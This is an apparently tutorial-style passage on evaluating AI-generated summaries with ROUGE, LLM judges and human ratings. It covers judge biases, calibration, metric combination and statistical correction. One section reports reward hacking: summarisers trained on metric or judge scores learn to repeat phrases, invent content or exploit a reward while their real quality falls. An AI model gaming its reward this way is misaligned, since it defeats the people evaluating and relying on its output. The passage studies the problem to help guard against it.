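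A judge can also choose its own worse answer simply because the question is hard. To separate uncertainty about hard questions from real self-preference, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a competing answer and replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost to that competing answer.

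Self-preference = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

If a judge picks its own summary 40% of the time when that summary is worse, and picks another model's summary 35% of the time when that one is worse, then self-preference accounts for five percentage points of the 40%, and poor judging accounts for the other 35.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to four earlier studies, including the one on news summaries, for which GPT-5 decided which summary was better. Across all tasks, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Having the judge reason before choosing did little to reduce the remaining self-preference.

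Stronger judges sometimes favoured their own answers more than weaker judges did. On open-ended questions from AlpacaEval, Qwen 2.5 7B picked its own worse answers 37.6% of the time, and self-preference accounted for 4.9 percentage points of that. The 32-billion-parameter version picked its own worse answers 22.3% of the time, but self-preference accounted for 11.9 points.

This test can't detect a general preference for model-written text, because the replacement answer also comes from a language model. Excluding a model's scores for its own summaries is only a partial remedy because, as Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues acknowledge, the remaining judges may share its preferences.

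### The order of the summaries

Many LLM judges favour a summary because of its position in the prompt. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, using pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-3.5 answered each question twice, so the answers in a pair were very similar, and the judges compared them in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
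|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

This test was deliberately hard and used models that are now obsolete, but Fang and colleagues still found position preferences in newer small models. Their larger judges tended to choose the last summary, while the smaller ones tended to choose the first. The effect was strongest when the summaries were similar, so position bias matters most when a team compares a system with a slightly improved version of it.

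Suppose two systems are equally good, and a judge with GPT-4's percentages is always shown system A's summary first. If the consistent verdicts are evenly divided, A wins 32.5% of comparisons on content and another 30% because of its position, for a total win rate of 62.5%.

The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as ties. This doubles the number of judge calls and, in the GPT-4 test, would have turned about a third of the comparisons into ties. Randomising the order requires no extra calls and removes the advantage on average, but individual verdicts remain unreliable. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues randomised the order separately for every judge and source.

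Zheng and colleagues also added three examples of good judgments to the prompt. GPT-4's consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but each call cost four times as much. They warned that more consistent verdicts are not necessarily more accurate and that the examples might introduce new biases.

Correcting for the order in which a judge sees the summaries doesn't remove its other preferences. Fang and colleagues counted a choice only if it stayed the same when the order of the summaries changed, and their judges still favoured model-written summaries.

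### Length and the wording of the question

A longer summary can include more of the source, so some preference for length is reasonable. It becomes a bias when a judge rewards extra words that add no information. Zheng and colleagues tested for this bias with 23 chatbot answers that contained lists. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then inserted the new version before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4.

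GPT-4 was less reliable on summaries. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. They used GPT-4 to compare summaries of Reddit posts from DPO with those from PPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains a model to produce texts with high scores.

GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did when given a simple prompt that asked which summary better covered the important information. The researchers therefore wrote a second prompt that also asked which summary was more concise. The table shows how often each system's summaries beat those of PPO at temperature 0, PPO's best setting.

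| System | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Training on human-written summaries only | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO at temperature 1 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

In the main comparison, DPO lost to PPO with the simple prompt but won with the concise one, as it did with people. The concise prompt also raised GPT-4's estimate for the second system, though it was still 11 points too low, and did not raise the estimate for the third.

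The concise prompt gave a better win rate for DPO mainly because it made GPT-4's errors more balanced between the two systems, not because single verdicts became more accurate. GPT-4 agreed with people on 70% of the DPO comparisons with the simple prompt and 67% with the concise one, while people agreed with each other on 65%. A team that only checks agreement on single verdicts can therefore miss an error that changes which system wins.

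Researchers can also correct for length after collecting the verdicts. Stiennon and colleagues did this with logistic regression, using the identities of the two systems and the ratio of their summaries' lengths. In this kind of model,

log-odds that A beats B = q(A) − q(B) + b × log(length of A / length of B)

where q is a system's quality and b is the effect of length. Suppose q(A) − q(B) = 0.6, b = 1, and A's summaries average 40 words while B's average 30. The log-odds are 0.6 + 0.29 = 0.89, so A wins 71% of comparisons. Setting the length term to zero gives a win rate of 65%.

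In their own data, this correction lowered the win rate of summarisers trained on human feedback by about five percentage points, but their larger model still beat the reference summaries about 65% of the time.

The correction works for human preferences as well as for LLM judges, but it assumes that length itself has no value. If users want more detail, removing the effect of length also removes part of what makes a summary good. Giving all systems the same word limit avoids some of this problem if they keep to it, but GPT-3.5 didn't. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues had to ask it for 25 words to get summaries of about 50.

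### Training a summariser to get a high score

A judge's preferences do more harm when developers train a summariser on its scores. Training makes the rewarded features more common, including any that people don't like. When the score rises but the summaries don't improve, researchers call it reward hacking.

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) gave an early example with ROUGE. The paper used reinforcement learning to maximise ROUGE, then had five people rate each summary for readability and relevance. The model trained only on ROUGE had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, but people rated its summaries the least readable. The model that combined ROUGE with ordinary training on reference summaries received the highest human ratings.

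Two studies from 2019 tried other rewards. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* used question answering to check whether a summary contained the source's content. Human ratings of relevance improved, but readability suffered when the parts of the reward had equal weights instead of weights learned from human ratings. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* used a reward learned from human ratings. This produced lower ROUGE scores than training on ROUGE did, but three people rated the summaries significantly higher in a test of only 20 articles. Training on ROUGE-L led to repeated content in six of the 20 summaries, compared with two for the learned reward.

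Stiennon and colleagues showed that a learned reward also fails if training goes too far. They trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of summaries, so that it gave the preferred summary a higher score. They then trained a summariser to maximise

Reward = r − β × log(P(new) / P(original))

where r is the reward model's score, and P(new) and P(original) are the probabilities that the trained and original summarisers assign to the summary. The second term penalises summaries that the original summariser would be unlikely to write. A small β allows the summariser to change more.

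Light training against the reward model produced summaries that people liked better. With more training, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people liked the summaries less. Eventually, people preferred the summaries that the reward model scored lower. The reward model had learned from a limited range of summaries, and heavy training produced summaries outside that range.

The reward model also favoured longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human raters.

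The same thing can happen without any training. Stiennon and colleagues had a summariser write several versions of each summary and picked the one with the highest score. With ROUGE as the score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models. Using an LLM judge to pick the best of many summaries also optimises for the judge's preferences, and the risk grows with the number of versions.

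ROUGE became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with people on about 57% of summary pairs from models trained only on human-written summaries, but on about 50%, no better than guessing, of pairs from the model trained on human feedback. The reward model still agreed with people on 62% of those pairs. A metric may therefore stop working after a summariser is optimised, even if the summariser was not trained on that metric.

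An LLM judge can replace people as the source of the reward in training. Liu, Iter and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model trained on G-Eval's scores might learn the judge's criteria instead of the real ones. Song, Yun and colleagues (*Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, 2024) tested how much the kind of feedback matters. They had Llama 3 models score summaries from 13 systems, paired high-scoring summaries with lower-scoring ones, and trained Llama 3 8B on the pairs with DPO.

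| Feedback | Correlation with people | Rejected summaries that came from older, non-LLM systems | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B judge, one overall score | 0.36 | 61% | 0.628 |
| 70B judge, one overall score | 0.47 | 74% | 0.662 |
| 70B judge, three dimensions from 1 to 5 | 0.59 | 81% | 0.662 |
| 70B judge, checks of sentences and key facts | 0.65 | 31% | 0.735 |

Without this training, the model scored 0.632, so feedback from the small judge made it slightly worse. Its factual consistency fell from 0.864 to 0.836.

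The third column suggests why detailed checks worked best. When summaries were rated from 1 to 5, most of the rejected ones came from old systems, so the model mainly learned not to write like those systems. The detailed checks also found faults in summaries by LLMs, and these faults are closer to the errors that Llama makes.

The scores in the last column come from an automated evaluation of faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. This evaluation appears to measure much the same things as the detailed feedback, so it may favour the model trained on that feedback. The scores are not evidence that people would see an equally large improvement.

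Later studies have found reward hacking in practice. *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained to summarise speech using scores from a larger teacher model. The trained model sometimes repeated phrases or invented content, and the teacher still gave these summaries high scores. A further round of DPO, with GPT-4.1 choosing between pairs of summaries, reduced the invented content because GPT-4.1 didn't share the teacher's weakness.

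A separate judge can also detect when a model has learned to exploit its reward. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that condense information about a user into a short text. One model had learned to exploit a reward based on token probabilities. The judge, OpenAI's o1, gave this model lower scores for accuracy and conciseness than it gave the others. Human annotators checked the judge's scores and reasons.

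*Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) also used separate evaluations to guard against reward hacking. A summariser trained on automated scores improved on most of G-Eval's dimensions but gained less on ROUGE and BERTScore. The G-Eval gains show that the summariser improved on more than its training score. But if the training score and G-Eval both reward the same kinds of text, both can rise without the summaries getting better, and only human ratings can reveal this.

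People who check summaries find only the faults they look for. For *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), two of the researchers read 200 random summaries from models they had rewarded for covering the right topics. They found no excessive repetition of topic words, the most obvious way to exploit that reward. A blind comparison with summaries the models wrote before the training could also reveal faults that nobody had predicted.

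## Building a pipeline from the three signals

Word-overlap metrics miss wrong names, LLM judges have biases that people don't share, and people read too slowly to rate every summary. A team can still use all three by running the metrics and LLM judges on every summary and having people read some of the summaries to check the scores.

### Four stages

Suppose a hospital generates 10,000 summaries of patient records a month. With the times and prices that Croxford and colleagues measured for hospital summaries, a pipeline could look like this.

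| Stage | Summaries | What the team learns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap checks | All 10,000 | Which summaries are broken or stray from the source's wording | Almost nothing |
| LLM judge | All 10,000 | A score for each quality dimension | $500 and 61 hours of computing |
| Random human sample | 200 | How good the summaries are and how often the judge is wrong | 33 physician hours |
| Selected human reading | 300 | What is wrong with suspicious summaries | 50 physician hours |

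Physicians would need 1,667 hours to read all 10,000 summaries. Using a separate judge prompt for each dimension may cost several times as much as the table shows, but still far less than paying physicians.

Automated checks can find faults that take no judgement to detect, such as empty output, text in the wrong language or a phrase repeated three times. They can also list the numbers and drug names in a summary that don't occur in the record, and calculate word overlap with the source. Only broken output should lead to automatic rejection, because a harmless paraphrase also lowers overlap. If references exist, ROUGE is worth recording too. Its formula never changes, so a sudden drop means the summaries, the references or the documents have changed.

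The judge then rates the summary on each dimension, with the source in its prompt. For factual consistency, it should check the summary sentence by sentence. The judge can be one model or a panel, but no model should judge its own summaries.

The team also needs to record the judge's exact version, prompt and scale. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges check exam answers, switching the model changed the share of errors that were wrongful acceptances by up to 56 percentage points, though accuracy rarely changed much. A new judge can therefore be about as accurate as the old one and still accept far more bad summaries, so the team has to compare its ratings with human ratings again.

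People rate the random sample on the same dimensions as the judge, using the same definitions and without seeing its scores. The selected reading covers summaries with low judge scores, summaries on which the signals conflict, and any kinds of case the team already knows are easy for people and hard for judges.

### Why the random sample must stay separate

Selected cases are unusual by design, so they can't show how good the summaries are overall. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 summaries are bad. The judge flags 1,000 summaries, of which 600 are bad, and misses the other 400 bad ones. The table shows what people would find on average if they read 200 random summaries and 300 of the flagged ones.

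| | All summaries | Random sample | Selected cases | Both human sets combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 (600 bad) | 20 (12 bad) | 300 (180 bad) | 320 (192 bad) |
| Not flagged | 9,000 (400 bad) | 180 (8 bad) | 0 | 180 (8 bad) |
| Share that is bad | 10% | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| Share of bad summaries that the judge caught | 60% | 60% | 100% | 96% |

A team that combines the two sets would conclude that 40% of its summaries are bad and that the judge catches nearly all of them, and both conclusions would be badly wrong. Estimates from the random sample are right on average but imprecise, since 20 bad summaries out of 200 are compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 15%.

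A randomly drawn summary that is also flagged stays in the random sample. The team mixes the random and flagged sets before rating and doesn't tell raters which set a summary came from, so that they don't look harder for faults in the flagged ones. The team can combine the results only if it knows each summary's chance of selection and corrects for it statistically.

The selected cases are better suited to improving the judge. The team may find, for example, that the judge accepts wrong dates, and can then change its prompt. After such a change, the old comparison with human ratings no longer applies, so the judge has to score the random sample again. If the team used that sample to write the new prompt, it needs a new random sample, because the judge will probably do better on those examples than on others.

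### A mean, weights or a gate

Some decisions require a single score. The table shows three ways of combining the dimension scores for two invented summaries. The weights are 0.1 for coherence, 0.6 for factual consistency, 0.1 for fluency and 0.2 for relevance. The gate rejects any summary with a factual consistency score below 4.

| Summary | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Plain mean | Weighted mean | Gate |
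|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: polished, with a wrong dose | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.25 | 3.2 | Rejected |
| Y: clumsy but correct | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.75 | 4.4 | Accepted |

The plain mean ranks X, the summary with the wrong dose, above Y. The weighted mean puts Y first only because factual consistency has such a large weight. With weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, X would score 4.1 and Y 3.9. In any weighted mean, high enough scores for writing quality can offset a factual error.

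A team can fit the weights to people's overall ratings instead of choosing them by hand. But people seem to forgive single errors in summaries that are mostly right, so scores computed with the fitted weights will also penalize such errors only lightly.

A gate prevents this trade-off but can reject many correct summaries. If a checker accepts 82.5% of supported claims, as GauntletScore did, and its mistakes are independent, a correct summary with eight claims has a 0.825⁸ = 0.21 probability of passing. Mistakes within one summary are probably related, so the real figure should be higher, but discarding every rejected summary would still lose many correct ones. It makes more sense to send rejected summaries to a second checker or a person. A gate suits prescriptions better than news digests, where a false alarm may do more harm than a small error.

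### Weights fitted to human ratings

Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2024), in *METAMETRICS*, tested how much a fitted combination of metrics improves on the best single one. They converted each metric to a scale from 0 to 1 and combined the results in two ways. One was a weighted sum:

Combined score = w₁ × metric 1 + w₂ × metric 2 + …

One method searched for the metric weights that gave the combined score the highest Kendall correlation with human ratings. It tried a set of weights, used the results so far to predict which others might work well, and repeated this about a hundred times. The other method, XGBoost, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, so it can learn that one metric matters only when another is high.

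The researchers fitted the combinations on 510 SummEval summaries and tested them on 1,190 others. The table gives Kendall correlations with the human ratings. "Two metrics" means the two that correlated best with the ratings during fitting, presumably UniEval and G-Eval.

| Method | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.413 | 0.353 | 0.359 | 0.324 | 0.362 |
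| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.429 | 0.413 | 0.409 | 0.437 | 0.422 |
| Weighted sum, two metrics | 0.461 | 0.428 | 0.409 | 0.449 | 0.437 |
| XGBoost, two metrics | 0.476 | 0.436 | 0.430 | 0.445 | 0.447 |
| XGBoost, all metrics | 0.476 | 0.367 | 0.404 | 0.447 | 0.424 |
| XGBoost, without LLM-based metrics | 0.192 | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.276 | 0.210 |

The best combination beat G-Eval by 0.025, although the paper's text gives the gain as 0.023. Ignoring ties, that is about one more correctly ordered pair in every 80. Nearly half of the gain came from coherence, where UniEval and G-Eval are about equally good and combining them can help most. For fluency, the weighted sum matched G-Eval, probably because it gave G-Eval all the weight. Combining many weak metrics helped much less. Without the LLM-based metrics, the best result was half of G-Eval's.

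A plain mean of the metrics scored 0.151, but it apparently left out UniEval and G-Eval, so the results don't show whether fitted weights beat a simple average of those two. On machine translation, where Winata and colleagues also fitted combinations, the plain mean did about as well as the fitted ones. Its average correlation was 0.824, compared with 0.819 for the fitted weighted sum and 0.825 for XGBoost. The plain mean is a reasonable first choice for a team with few human ratings.

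### When the weights meet a new system

Fitted weights can overfit, meaning they reflect chance patterns in the data. XGBoost's correlation for factual consistency was 0.436 when it used two metrics, but only 0.367 when it used all of them. With only 510 summaries to learn from, it probably found patterns that didn't hold for the other summaries.

Even the test on 1,190 other summaries was fairly easy. Each system in SummEval summarised 100 articles, so separating out 510 summaries must have put at least one system's summaries in both sets, and probably every system's. The test therefore can't show how well the weights would work for a new summariser, which is usually what a team wants to evaluate.

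Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Bidimensional Leaderboards*, ran the harder test. They chose weights that minimised

the sum of (human score − weighted sum of metrics)² + λ × the sum of the weights' absolute values

The second term is a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the researchers set λ so that three metrics remained. Then, for each system in turn, they removed all its human ratings, fitted the weights on the other systems and predicted the missing ratings.

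The combination did better than COMET alone on translation but worse on summarization. COMET is a translation metric that compares texts using a multilingual language model. For Chinese–English translation, the combination had a correlation of 0.61 with expert ratings, compared with 0.55 for COMET, the best single metric. For summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, the combination reached only 0.29, compared with 0.41 for COMET alone.

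Kasai and colleagues traced the poor result to one unusual system, a version of GPT-2 that hadn't been trained on the dataset's summaries. It had a disproportionate effect on the weights, and the combination beat COMET once they removed it. But a team can't remove such a system if it is the one that needs evaluating. A new language model may differ as much from last year's summarisers as GPT-2 did from the others. Leaving out one system at a time shows in advance how badly the weights could fail.

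The translation result also suggests combining metrics that make different mistakes. Removing the reference-free metric COMET-QE lowered the correlation from 0.61 to 0.57, while removing either of the other two made no difference. Both of those compare the translation with a reference, so they probably make similar mistakes. In a summarisation pipeline, a second word-overlap metric will likewise add less than a checker that compares the summary with the source.

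Kasai and colleagues also measured whether metrics favour machine-written text over human text of the same quality:

Metric score = b₀ × (1 if a machine wrote the text, otherwise 0) + b₁ × human rating + article effect + random error

On CNN/DailyMail, b₀ was 0.33 for ROUGE-L, so machine summaries scored a third of a standard deviation higher than human ones that experts had rated equally. For COMET-QE, b₀ was 0.02. The human summaries were the dataset's flawed highlights, which makes the estimates less reliable. A team can use the same formula to check whether its judge favours a new summariser, by replacing "a machine wrote the text" with "the new system wrote the text".

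### Putting scores on the right level

A threshold such as "publish everything above 0.8" requires calibrated scores, which weights chosen for rank correlation don't guarantee. *Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization* (Liu, Brahma and Henao, 2026) defines a score as calibrated if, for every p, summaries with a predicted score of p have an average true score of p.

Their method uses isotonic regression, which replaces raw scores with corrected ones that never fall as the raw score rises. Suppose a judge gives four groups of summaries raw scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and people give them average scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. People rated the third group lower than the second, although the judge rated it higher, so the method gives both groups the average of their human scores, 0.45. The corrected scores are 0.3, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.9.

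One correction may not suit every kind of text, since a judge could be too strict on medical summaries and too lenient on news. The researchers therefore use embeddings to group similar document-summary pairs, then fit a separate correction for each group.

In most of the experiments, a small model predicts the scores that expensive LLM-based metrics would give, and calibration brings its predictions closer to those scores. Counting ties, the new method came first on an average of 4.78 of six quality dimensions, compared with 2.22 for an older method. Using the small model can reduce computing costs, but it also reproduces any errors in the expensive metrics.

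Liu, Brahma and Henao ran one smaller test with human ratings of factual consistency. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average calibration error fell from 0.017 to 0.007, but the average squared error rose from 0.052 to 0.060. Calibration error compares only the averages of summaries with similar scores, so it can fall even if individual scores become less accurate. A judge that gave every summary the average human rating would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell good summaries from bad ones. The older method improved both measures, reducing squared error to 0.047. A team that calibrates its judge should therefore check both measures on ratings it didn't use for fitting.

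### How many researchers check their judges

All of these methods need human ratings, but many researchers don't compare their LLM judge with human raters. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. About 22% of the papers covered summarisation. In 2025, 46% of papers used an LLM judge, 43% used human evaluation and 16% compared the two.

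The survey's best-known figure, "fewer than 8%", is the share of all its 3,334 papers, many of them older than LLM judges, that validated an LLM judge against people. Vaugrante and Hagendorff misquote it as the share of papers using an LLM judge that did so. The first version of the survey, *Order in the Evaluation Court*, reports that 433 papers used both a judge and human evaluation, and that 254 of these compared the two, which is 7.6% of the total. Among papers from 2025 that used a judge, 16 of 46, or about 35%, validated it. Roughly two thirds didn't, which is a serious gap but much smaller than the misquoted figure implies.

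These numbers are approximate. When researchers read 90 of the papers themselves, they agreed with the LLM in 88.9% of cases about whether a comparison existed. Some papers may also have relied on an earlier validation of the same judge, which is reasonable only if the texts and instructions are similar.

Papers that did compare the two found closer agreement on overall quality than on fluency. In the first version, average correlations for overall quality ranged from 0.47 to 0.71, depending on the coefficient, compared with 0.35 for fluency. However, the software used to extract the results had lost most of the papers' tables and found only about four results per paper, where people found 14. Yang and colleagues later used results that people had extracted and again found poor agreement on fluency. A good correlation for overall quality therefore doesn't justify using a judge's scores for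 individual qualities such as fluency.

### The alternative annotator test

Even when researchers report a correlation, it is hard to say whether 0.5 is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask instead whether the judge represents a group of human raters at least as well as one of its members does. Their test has five steps:

1. At least three people and the judge rate the same 50 to 100 summaries.
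2. The researcher leaves out one person and, for each summary, measures how far the judge's score and that person's score are from the scores of the remaining raters.
3. The researcher calculates how often the judge is at least as close as the person, and how often the person is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. The judge wins against this person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε.
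5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The distance in step 2 is the square root of the average squared difference. Suppose the left-out rater gives a summary 3, the other two give it 4 and 5, and the judge gives it 4. The judge's distance is √((0² + 1²)/2) = 0.71, and the left-out rater's is √((1² + 2²)/2) = 1.58, so the judge is closer to the other two raters.

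Suppose that over 100 summaries the judge is closer on 40, the rater is closer on 35, and they tie on 25. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 0.65 and the rater's is 0.60. The difference of 0.05 is not statistically significant, so without an allowance the judge doesn't win. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge's share only has to exceed 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, and it clearly does.

The allowance represents the money and effort that a judge saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. With an allowance of 0.2, a judge can pass even if it represents the group slightly worse than an expert does. A hospital may not accept that for factual errors, so it should choose the allowance before it knows the result.

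To compare judges, the researchers average the judge's share over all the people left out. They call this the average advantage probability.

### Results on SummEval

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 against SummEval's three experts, with an allowance of 0.2. When the prompt contained only instructions, no model won against any of the experts. Adding four rated examples helped considerably. The table gives averages over 100 random samples of 100 ratings each. A judge needs a winning rate of at least 0.5 to pass.

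| Judge | Winning rate, no examples | Winning rate, four examples | Advantage probability, no examples | Advantage probability, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

The examples helped at least partly by changing how often the judges used each score. Experts gave 89% of summaries a 5 for factual consistency, while most judges given no examples gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. Asking the judges to reason before scoring barely helped, with winning rates of at most 0.03.

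These results combine all four dimensions. When Calderon and colleagues tested each dimension separately, most judges passed for coherence and relevance but failed for factual consistency and fluency. They found a similar split in ratings of skin lesion images, where every judge tested passed for features related to colour but had trouble with shape, such as irregular borders. A team might therefore replace a human rater with a judge for coherence but still have people check the facts.

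A judge can also do well on this test while detecting very little. The small model Mistral 7B had the highest advantage probability of the six judges given no examples, 0.62, although its scores correlated at only 0.12 with the experts'. Like the experts, it gave nearly every summary a 5 for factual consistency, so it was usually at least as close to the remaining experts as the left-out expert was. A judge that always answered 5 would do well for the same reason without finding a single error. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare scores more weight in such cases. A simpler precaution is to report how many of the bad summaries the judge caught.

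The choice of human raters also affects the result. SummEval's experts had seen each other's scores, which probably made the test harder for a judge. A judge can easily beat careless raters, so the result means little unless the researcher also reports how well the raters agreed. A pass applies only to the kinds of summaries tested, so a team still needs people to rate a random sample when its documents or its summariser change.

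### What disagreements between the signals can mean

The way the signals conflict often suggests where to look for the cause. The table lists likely causes, but one summary can have several faults.

Two of the patterns concern disagreement between people. Kasai and colleagues re-examined SummEval summaries on which crowd workers and experts disagreed, and mostly sided with the experts. The crowd workers had overrated fluent but inaccurate summaries and underrated ones that combined facts from different parts of an article. One of the researchers made these judgments, so they are weaker evidence than an independent review would be.

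| Pattern | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Low ROUGE, high judge score, high human score | The summary is good but uses other words or facts than the reference | Score it against several references, or only against the source |
| Low ROUGE, high judge score, low human score | The judge rewarded polish and missed an error or omission | Have the rater mark the fault, then have a different judge check that passage against the source |
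| High ROUGE, low judge score, low human score | The summary repeats the reference's wording but changes a name, number or "not" | Compare these details with the source |
| High ROUGE, high judge score, low human score | The reference omits what readers need, or the rater applied a different standard | Ask the rater for a reason and read the reference next to the source |
| High ROUGE, low judge score, high human score | The judge rejected a valid paraphrase, or the rater missed a real error | Have the judge cite the source sentence and a second person review it |
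| High overlap with the source, low human score | Copied sentences are misleading when placed together | Ask a reader what each pronoun refers to, then check the answers in the source |
| High crowd score, low expert score | The summary is fluent but inaccurate | Have the expert point to the contradicting passage |
| Low crowd score, high expert score | The summary combines facts from distant parts of the source | Show the crowd workers all the relevant passages |
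| The judge prefers a different summary when their order changes | The summaries are similar and position decides | Run both orders and count conflicting verdicts as ties |
| Judge scores rise after an update to the summariser, human scores don't | The new summaries are longer or suit the judge's taste | Have people compare old and new summaries of equal length without knowing which is which |
| Judge scores change on summaries that haven't changed | The provider updated the model, or someone edited the prompt | Rescore a fixed set of old summaries with every new version |

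## Correcting automated scores with a small set of human ratings

In the hospital example, an LLM judge scores all 10,000 summaries and physicians rate a random 200. The judge's average score is precise but may be systematically too high or too low. The physicians' ratings don't have this bias, but with only 200 of them, their average is imprecise. Several statistical methods combine the two into an estimate that is right on average and more precise than the 200 ratings alone. These methods correct a system's average score, not the scores of individual summaries.

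### Control variates

The human average is uncertain because the rated summaries may happen to be better or worse than the rest, and because different people rate the same summary differently. An automated metric can reduce the first problem. If the metric's average is higher on the rated summaries than on all summaries, the sample probably contains too many good ones, and the human average is probably too high.

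Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, made this adjustment with control variates, a standard technique for reducing random error in simulations. They first standardise the metric by subtracting its mean over all the system's summaries and dividing by its standard deviation. The standardised metric, g, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For n rated summaries,

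Estimate = (1/n) × the sum of (human rating − α × g)

Here α is the covariance between g and quality, where a summary's quality is the average rating it would get from an unlimited number of people. Since g averages zero over all summaries, subtracting α × g doesn't change the estimate on average, however biased the metric is.

The gain in precision follows from the variances. Let σ_f² be the variance in quality between summaries and σ_a² the annotator noise, the variance between different people's ratings of the same summary. The plain average of n ratings has a variance of (σ_f² + σ_a²)/n. Subtracting α × g changes σ_f² to σ_f² − 2α² + α² = σ_f² − α². The correlation between the metric and quality is ρ = α/σ_f, so the new variance is (σ_f²(1 − ρ²) + σ_a²)/n. Dividing the old variance by the new one, and writing γ for σ_a²/σ_f², gives

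Efficiency = (1 + γ)/(1 − ρ² + γ)

If γ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the efficiency is 2/1.75 = 1.14. The team then needs 1.75/2 = 87.5% as many ratings for the same precision, which saves 12.5% of them. In general, the share of ratings saved is ρ²/(1 + γ).

| Correlation with quality (ρ) | No annotator noise (γ = 0) | γ = 0.36 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 18% | 12.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 36% | 25% |
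| 0.9 | 81% | 60% | 41% |

Chaganty and colleagues proved that no unbiased estimator using the same metric and ratings has a lower worst-case variance than theirs. The method works only if the team runs the metric on many more summaries than people rate, because otherwise the metric's average is as uncertain as the average human rating.

The correlation in the formula is between automated scores and human ratings across individual summaries by one system. A system-level correlation of 0.9 doesn't justify using the bottom row of the table, and neither does a correlation calculated over a mixture of good and bad systems.

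### The cost of annotator noise

Chaganty and colleagues tested the method on answers to questions and on four systems' summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. Crowd workers rated the summaries' fluency, redundancy and overall quality from 1 to 3, but didn't judge whether they contained the right content. They also edited each summary to improve it, and the amount of editing served as another measure of quality. With word-overlap metrics and a measure of sentence similarity, the savings were only 7 to 13%.

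The metrics correlated only weakly with human ratings. Of 2,000 summaries, 360 scored above 0.5 for similarity to the reference but needed heavy editing. One of these scored 0.72 although it said twice that an organisation "would probe both companies", and the workers rewrote it completely. An LLM judge that correlated better with human ratings would further reduce the number of ratings needed, but noise in the annotators' ratings would still limit the gain.

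The noise depended on the task people were given. The ratio γ was 1.23 for fluency, 1.00 for overall quality and 0.61 for redundancy, but only 0.36 for the amount of editing. Post-editing therefore had about a third of the relative noise of overall ratings, but it raised the price from about $0.15 to $0.40 per summary. Without a metric, post-editing needs 68% as many summaries for the same precision relative to the spread in quality, so it costs more in total. With a metric, it becomes cheaper only if the metric's correlation with quality reaches about 0.99. Editing also measures something slightly different, since a summary can be easy to fix and still contain a serious error.

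For a team with a fixed number of ratings, having one person rate each summary is more efficient than having two people rate half as many summaries. Both plans average out annotator noise equally well, but the first covers more summaries. The team still needs two people to rate some of the summaries so that it can measure the noise.

Chaganty and colleagues also estimated the efficiency that better raters or metrics could achieve. It would be 1.42 to 1.69 with noiseless raters and 2.38 to 7.25 with a perfect metric. The second range is probably too optimistic, because a perfect metric's efficiency cannot exceed (1 + γ)/γ, which is 2 for overall quality and 3.8 for editing. They simulated a perfect metric by averaging the two or three human ratings of each summary, so the simulated metric included the same random errors as the ratings it was supposed to predict.

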